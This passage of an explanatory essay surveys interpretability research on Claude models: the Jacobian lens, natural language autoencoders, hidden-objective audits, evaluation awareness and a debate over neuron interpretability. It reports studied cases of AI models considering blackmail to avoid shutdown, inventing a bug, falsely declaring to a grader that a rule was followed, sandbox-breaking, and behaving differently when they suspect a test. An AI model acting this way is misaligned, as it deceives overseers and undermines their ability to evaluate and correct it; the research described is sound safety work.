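The second announcement uses a quicker tool that needs no transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes its framework from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. The researchers looked for a similar workspace in Claude,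 but took no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ on piece of text $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the last layer's activation on the same piece or a later one, $t'$. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final activation moves when someone slightly nudges each number in the earlier one. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

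$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ converts it into the form that the last layer uses. The model's final step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readout. An activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text, so averaging across texts captures the effect that the activation tends to have on the model's output.

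Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether Claude uses it, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". Each word has its own direction in the activations, and the swap exchanges the amounts of the two directions. For example, 3 units of spider and 0.5 of ant become 0.5 of spider and 3 of ant. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, Claude's answer changed to "6".

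The swap might have changed the answer directly, because the spider direction could already contain some "8" and the ant direction some "6". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if Claude works out the animal before the number of legs.

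The researchers also counted failures, which the 2025 papers mostly couldn't do. On 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test required the same swap to work for several questions about one thing. For example, replacing France with China should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

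The researchers call the patterns that the lens can read the J-space. It holds about 25 words' worth of content at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The researchers split the representation of an intermediate concept into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger part changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped that part from feeding back into the J-space.

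But much of what Claude does bypasses this workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

### Blackmail, and what the lens would miss

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens "a natural tool for model safety auditing". In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed the words "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scene as staged.

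The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words of the second kind. The share of runs in which Claude wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. So Claude's recognition of the test had been preventing some bad behaviour, which an auditor reading only the outputs would not have seen. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused and gave ethical reasons.

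The same experiment shows why the readout would be an unreliable warning of harmful behaviour. The unaltered model had "leverage" and "murder" in its workspace but did not blackmail anyone. The words might have meant that Claude was considering coercion, or only that it recognised the kind of scenario it had been given.

Other examples came from Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, Claude failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" when Claude made that decision and "fake" as it began to add the bug. These readings help investigators work out what happened, though they could also have caught the invention by checking the code.

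The main limitation is that well-practised behaviour can run outside the workspace, and the researchers say a "sufficiently practiced misaligned behavior might do likewise". A model that had lied often enough in training might lie without using the workspace. The researchers also acknowledge that the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, doesn't have that restriction.

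Anthropic wrote in its post about the paper that without its J-space, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The paper's results are more mixed. Two-step reasoning collapsed under the strongest version of the removal, and translation and summarising got much worse. But Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and it kept much more of its ability to solve maths problems when it could write out its steps. The post used France to illustrate the workspace's flexibility, and swaps worked better for countries than for any other category.

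Outside coverage focused mostly on consciousness. The law firm Paul, Weiss titled its podcast *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* In *Mind the J-Space*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha described people arguing over whether Claude's "inner monologue" counts as a mind, then explained that the paper's claim was narrower. Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, said the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, and reproduced a small example on an open model.

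Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, who had helped develop the theory that the researchers borrowed and who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, while the paper was being revised, partly in response to their questions. That is more scrutiny than most company research gets before publication, though Dehaene and Naccache are experts on the brain, not on auditing AI models.

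### What the interventions establish

Researchers at Anthropic have a good reply to the charge that they tell stories about diagrams. When they change the supposed intermediate step, the answer changes as they predict. Lindsey and colleagues add that looking without a fixed hypothesis can be valuable even if it often fails, because guessing the right mechanism in advance may be the hardest part. They hadn't guessed that Haiku plans its rhymes, and in 2026 the lens showed the same sort of planning in Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the model's rhyme from "coming fight" to "morning light".

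This meets most of the first requirement for assurance, that a finding accurately describe the model's computation, but only for the step the researchers changed. Ameisen and colleagues call their checks "very coarse". They usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the change had the largest effect. Their method of applying changes also guarantees that some features respond as the graph predicts, so Lindsey and colleagues relied mainly on changes in the model's final answer. Even if changing the Texas step changes Haiku's answer about Dallas, that answer could depend on both the Texas step and the shortcut.

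The interventions provide weaker evidence that the other requirements are met. They can't show that the researchers have covered enough of the model, because nobody can intervene on a mechanism they haven't found. There is better evidence that findings carry over to newer models, since similar swaps work in several generations of Claude. The Opus 4.6 examples involve misbehaviour that nobody planted, but it arose in test scenarios, and the researchers chose which cases to show.

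Training could be a particular problem for the lens, because the lens reads an activation by what it disposes the model to say, and developers train models on what they say. Gurnee and colleagues used this connection deliberately when they trained a model to state ethical principles if it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space during ordinary tasks, and its behaviour improved, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new words from the J-space undid most of the improvement, so in this case the words contributed to it. But other training might put honest-sounding words in a model's J-space without making the model honest, and then the lens would give false reassurance.

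Error rates are also missing. The 70% success rate for swaps measures how often an answer changes when researchers replace a concept they already know is relevant. It measures neither recall, which would require confirmed cases of models hiding something, nor how often words like "fraud" and "secret" come up in ordinary conversations.

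## Interpretability in audits of AI models

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and count how often an auditor finds it. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with one model. It has also used interpretability tools on Claude models it was about to release, where nobody knew in advance what there was to find. Promoters of interpretability have no stronger evidence than these audits that it helps with safety.

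### A model that exploits its grader

The exercise that Amodei cited in his essay comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. The audited model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human rater. Reward models score some answers wrongly, and Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit these errors and hide that it was doing so.

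*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers introduced the flaw. They first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent academic paper attributed to a group at Oxford. The fictional paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and others are harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences without revealing why.

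An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model does this, and dozens of other odd things, because it believes reward models will like them.

As Amodei reported, several human teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Access to the training data now seems to have mattered more than the tools. Anthropic's blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that in the company's earlier experiments the tools worked by helping the auditor trace the strange behaviour to the data that caused it. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors with AI agents, the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. In the paper on the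 same research as the blog post, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that in this setting a sparse autoencoder is a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

An ordinary search engine also works. In the experiments, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. Interpretability tools did not help these agents. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the second stage and mostly looked there.

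Developers have their own training data, so searching it is a good way to audit a model. But this works only if a document in the data describes the flaw. If a model picks up a bad habit from thousands of slightly wrong rewards, searching the data won't reveal the cause.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are meant to help when no such document exists. Researchers who use them also don't have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features, because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, "an English description takes the place of the code". The method uses two more copies of the model under study.

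1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation $h$ from one layer. This copy never changes.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, reads a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector. At one point in the prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, the researchers insert $h$. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the paragraphs, without seeing $h$ or the original text, and produces a guess $\hat{h}$.
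4. Training rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that lead to a good guess, and adjusts the reconstructor to guess better.

If the paragraphs leave out something important about $h$, the reconstructor can't put it back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

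Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average, regardless of the paragraph, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The paragraphs can score well without being true or even readable. Two copies of a model could agree on a private code, and roughly that happened in early runs, when the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers fixed this by first training both copies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce such descriptions from the activation. This initial training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions "deliberately" steered Opus toward the kind of description they wanted.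 The explanations read like a train of thought partly because Opus wrote the first examples that way.

To check for a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the explanations' paragraphs, reworded them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. In one experiment, a prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Opus's activations. Opus gave odd numbers more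 often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed what Opus took the rule to be. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of Opus.

### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden objective. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the 2025 paper. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. Neither autoencoder was trained on the invented documents.

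Without access to the training data, agents using a natural language autoencoder found the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs. Agents without one found it in less than 3% of runs, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's explanations for the answer, and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive for adding it.

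The clearest measured benefit of interpretability in an audit is an improvement from under 3% to 12–15%. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, though it often mentioned individual preferences such as chocolate. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

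The planted flaw also suits the tool, because the target was trained on plain-English documents about its own motive, and the verbalizer began as a copy of the target. This advantage is legitimate, since Anthropic would also start with a copy of the target when auditing a real model. But the verbalizer might have more trouble describing a motive that was never written down in the training documents. The researchers raise this possibility, giving the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't describe, although other tools can detect it.

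The agents' task was to find the cause of the model's misalignment, so they knew it was misaligned. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often an agent with these tools would report misalignment in a model that has none. Natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, but they helped explain behaviours the agents could already see.

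### Invented details

Explanations from natural language autoencoders contain many false statements. For a rhyme about a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage on Korean royal history, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about particulars, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring words. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims when they read the explanations. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind seems unlikely to fix this.

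Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but auditors want claims like "the model is trying to avoid detection", which can't be checked that way. The rule about repetition comes from claims about texts, and the researchers say they haven't shown how well it works for claims about thinking. A probe is too simple to infer things that the activation doesn't contain, but the researchers point out that the verbalizer is a full language model and could do so.

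The reconstruction score isn't sufficient evidence either, because a description can identify an activation without conveying much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His explanations were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

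In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests closer to an auditor's work, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to decide from the explanation alone whether the square had misled the model. Auditors face this kind of question when they want to know whether a model repeated a user's mistake out of flattery or ignorance.

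Scores on this test rose for the first 100 rounds of training and then leveled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. On two other tests, performance improved early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. A developer who watched only the reconstruction score would have kept training while the tool became less useful for those tasks.

Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original paper, found that rewarding true statements during a short final phase of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they gave that reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, and vague statements are less likely to be false. They also found that Qwen could guess an essay writer's native language better from explanations of its own activations than from the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by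 reading the essay. Black-box methods may therefore recover much of what the explanations add if the model reading the text is capable enough.

Other groups have used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations named the word at 14–27% of positions, even though the autoencoders were trained on the models before the secret-word training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and recovered the word for most of the models they tested. These results matter because developers keep adjusting their models, and training a new autoencoder for every version would be expensive.

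An explanation also takes about 500 tokens for each token of the transcript, so explaining a whole transcript of 10,000 tokens would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that full coverage becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

### Claude Opus 4.6 before its release

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6, and the best result there involved a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation, explanations showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. In five conversations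 where the model switched to five different languages, the explanations referred to the correct language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This confirmed the guess independently of the autoencoder, which makes it a better test than most. But the autoencoder helped to explain a fault that any user could see, and the hidden flaws that Amodei worries about give no such starting point.

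In another case, which comes closer to dishonesty, Opus had to solve a sum using a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations mentioned deception, but only at the point where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had worked out 491 beforehand, noticed the conflict late, and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this conclusion by showing that Opus relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

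The most widely reported finding was about evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it thinks it's being tested, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Opus sometimes writes that it suspects a test, and the researchers wanted to know how often it suspects one without saying so. From each transcript they took 50 random tokens from Opus's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had another model look for signs that Opus thought it was in a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

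Explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though Claude never voiced any suspicion during that test. It was under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Two of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

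The researchers took about 5% as the noise level. Ten of the 16 evaluations exceeded it, and in seven of those the model never said that it suspected a test. The noise level is a rough estimate because it is based on two cases in 50, which a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14% could plausibly produce. Small errors also add up, because a single explanation is enough to flag a transcript. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, then $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts with 50 explanations would be flagged by mistake.

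Because nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes it is being tested, the researchers checked their measure of this belief by changing things that ought to affect it. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in all 11, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations they tried.

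The steering check mainly shows that a concept researchers have put into the activations can show up in the autoencoder's output, so it is less demanding than it looks. The realism check is closer to what an auditor needs. Together, the checks give good reason to think the measure tracks something related to suspicion. But 26% is not an estimate of how often Claude thinks it's in a test, and the researchers say the measure should be used only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

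One result partly shows how much the method misses. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder's explanations indicated. The random tokens mostly fell elsewhere in long responses, but even explanations for tokens right next to Claude's written suspicion didn't mention it. These are some of the few cases where the researchers had independent evidence of the suspicion.

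### Removing the suspicion

Once auditors know where a model represents that it is being tested, they can try to suppress that representation and run the test again. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. The card for Opus 4.6 devotes a section to such experiments, including behavioural audits, tests of deception and flattery, and a test of biological knowledge. The researchers computed the direction they suppressed by comparing the model's activations on two matching prompts, only one of which includes a statement that the model is being tested.

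Anthropic continued this work in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company looked in the model's activations for suspicion that it hadn't voiced, then intervened to suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Yalvaçer thinks this combination may be the most innovative part of the card.

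If the model behaves worse without the suspicion that it is being watched, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test by Gurnee and colleagues, some of its good behaviour depended on that suspicion. Unchanged behaviour is mildly reassuring, but only to the extent that the intervention worked, and the model might also represent the suspicion elsewhere.

Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos card's methods, reports that steering the model's activations towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering them towards negative emotions reduced them. Auditors who suppress a "test" direction and see more bad behaviour therefore need to compare the result with equally strong steering in other directions.

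Natural language autoencoders also contributed. In one training task, Mythos Preview was required to avoid macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. The autoencoders' explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The false declaration was visible in the code. The explanations added a motive, which is useful for deciding what to fix, but nobody could check it directly.

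### What the evidence counts for at release

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour pervasively without the company knowing. It gives four supporting arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad models, an examination of how these models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability has mostly been used in the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests.

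Anthropic concludes from each of the four arguments only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Its overall conclusion is "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But a model good at recognising tests could undermine several of them at once. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

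Anthropic's one recent change to its overall rating followed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, in which its models had broken into real organisations. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because uncertainty had increased after the company disclosed the incidents. The card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating and referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

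In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. To assess the risk, Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, testing by outside organisations and interpretability research, and it again rated the risk as low.

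Anthropic also reported a measure based on this model's internals. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of the automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked the model's suspicion to a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

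In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. The objection is fair, because if suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, readers would want to know whether it made those choices better or worse. Cheema also finds the wording around the figure so confusing that it is unclear even how often this happened.

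Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but thinks close calls about risk categories are ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic's published reasoning doesn't give interpretability a numerical weight. Incidents outside the audit changed the rating, but an increase in measured evaluation awareness from 35% to 43% between two versions of Mythos did not, perhaps rightly. Still, it is hard to name a readout that would have stopped the release.

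### What a clean audit is worth

How much should people relax when an audit finds nothing? It depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand and on how many flaws the audit would have caught. If $p$ is the prior probability of a flaw and $c$ is the share of flawed models the audit catches, and if it never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model with a clean result is flawed anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

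If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, the prior probability that a given model has one is 10%. These figures are assumptions for the calculation, since nobody knows the true proportion.

| Flawed models the audit catches | Flawed models it misses | Clean results in total | Chance that a clean result is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91% | 9 | 909 | 1.0% |
| 75% | 25 | 925 | 2.7% |
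| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 85 | 985 | 8.6% |
| 3% | 97 | 997 | 9.7% |

If an audit catches three-quarters of flaws, a clean result cuts the risk from 10% to 2.7%. If it catches a fifth, the risk is still 8.2%, so a clean result gives the developer very little assurance. The last two rows are close to the success rates of agents looking for the hidden objective without training data, with and without natural language autoencoders. The autoencoders made the auditor at least four times as likely to succeed, but a clean result with them lowers the risk by only about one percentage point more than one without them.

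The calculation is for a single audit run, but a developer can do many. If each run has a 15% chance of success and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of ten catches the flaw is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, and ten clean results would bring the risk down to about 2%. That is probably the best argument for using AI agents as auditors. But the runs aren't independent if they share a blind spot. If the researchers had read only the later layer, where reward models never came up, repeating the audit would not have made the autoencoder any more useful for finding the motive. Someone also has to recognise which of the ten reports is right.

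All of this requires a value for $c$, the catch rate. Nobody has one for flaws that arise by accident in training, because nobody has a set of models known to contain such flaws on which to test an audit. Audits of models with planted flaws do give a catch rate, but only for the kind of flaw planted, and the hidden-objective game used a single model with a single motive. Even there, the catch rate depended heavily on the auditor's access to data and choice of layer. An accidental flaw could be easier to find if it affects much of what the model does, or harder if it appears only in rare situations.

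Developers could learn something about $c$ by recording, whenever a model misbehaves in use, whether its auditors had found the cause. They could start with the cybersecurity incidents of 2026. The record would omit flaws that were never discovered, so it would probably overstate the catch rate, but it would at least cover flaws that nobody planted.

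## The 2026 claim that most neurons can be understood

An auditor who knew what every part of a model did would miss few flaws. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that this kind of knowledge may be much closer than the field believed. He claimed that most individual neurons each have one understandable job, and that researchers had misread the evidence against this.

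Some of that evidence came from his own work. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-wrote a 2020 paper on the neurons of image models and in 2023 launched OpenAI's effort to label neurons automatically, which rated only about 2% of them readable.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

One neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, became famous as evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. It responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The 2020 paper presented it as a clear example of such mixing, which researchers came to attribute to superposition.

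Cammarata looked at the pictures again for one thing they might all show, and decided it was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. Some predictions based on this interpretation hold up. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata found over a hundred other neurons in the same model that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

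On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. So "V-shape detector" is a better description than "cats and cars", though perhaps not a complete one.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron learns one thing early in training and then builds on it to learn related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to strings of jumbled characters from web addresses. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found that they were "pr" words too.

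In superposition, a network puts unrelated concepts in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of them doesn't help a researcher guess the others. Knowing one does help if the meanings grew out of each other. Cammarata doesn't rule superposition out, but he lists it last of five reasons a neuron might look mixed, after poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning by the network, and recursive generalisation.

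Others had made parts of this argument. An earlier forum post, *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, imagines a culture with separate words for a gate for people and a gate for vehicles, whose members would think the English word "gate" had two meanings. A commenter on another post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes a neuron whose activation rises both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, which would seem like a jumble to someone who had never heard of entropy. *Signal in the Noise* provides some experimental support. It studied concepts that seem unrelated but interfere with each other inside models, and found that interference patterns shared by two small models carried over to larger ones. This would be surprising if networks mixed concepts at random.

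Neurons would also give researchers a more stable set of parts to study, because every team studying a model would be looking at the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder's features depend on which autoencoder a team trains, and Astral Codex Ten reports that teams using sparse autoencoders to map the same model got different results.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, explains the idea in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, insulin and cigarette-wrapping machines. These seem unrelated, but they all come from Italy. The example also shows how the method could go wrong, because a clever person can find something that the items in almost any list have in common after the fact, and a language model can do it faster.

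Researchers could measure how often a labeller finds one main job where none exists, using a control similar to the randomised networks of Méloux and colleagues. They would mix the texts that most activate two unrelated neurons and give the mixture to the same labeller as if it came from one neuron. If the labeller found "one main job" in 5% of these fakes, a high figure for real neurons would be strong evidence that they have one. If it found one in 60% of the fakes, much of the figure would reflect the labeller's ability to find a common theme in unrelated texts.

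### What the 90% counts

The most quoted number in the essay is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates from "preliminary audits" that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

In many current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two sides, called poles, push the later layers in opposite directions. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive on legal contracts and negative on nursery rhymes. Each pole has one clear function, but the neuron as a whole might look like a mixture.

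Cammarata left the technical details of the audit to a companion paper, which will also cover similar results in much larger models such as Kimi K3. He has described a smaller exercise on GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, more concretely. Using current AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sample size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, but deciding what counts as one meaning adds much more uncertainty.

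Under Cammarata's generous rule, a neuron that means two or three things counts as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", since the network presumably treats them as similar. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that separates such meanings. It breaks a neuron's behaviour into small testable conditions, clusters them, and explains each cluster separately, so a neuron active on both causes and prepositions has two meanings. One version of the method found about five clusters per neuron in a layer of a Llama model. Both approaches could correctly describe the same neuron. Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him.

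The lower figure is from OpenAI's 2023 project, which used a stricter test. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then tried to predict from that description alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of a text. A neuron counted only if the predictions matched its real activations closely enough.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
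| Share counted as understood | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| Unit | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Test | Description predicts activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small offshoots |

The model, the unit, the tools and the test all differ between the first column and the last. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL columns are more informative because the model's weights are the same as in 2023, so the rise to 70% has to come from better tools, a looser test, or both. Cammarata's thesis implies that it's mostly the tools, while Nanda's objection suggests that a good part of it is the test. Scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 method would do much to settle this.

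### The poles left over

Qwen3-32B's published configuration has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, so the number of poles is

$$64 \times 25{,}600 \times 2 = 3{,}276{,}800$$

The 2–4% that nobody yet understands therefore comes to between about 66,000 and 131,000 poles, and the 7% with two jobs adds another 229,000.

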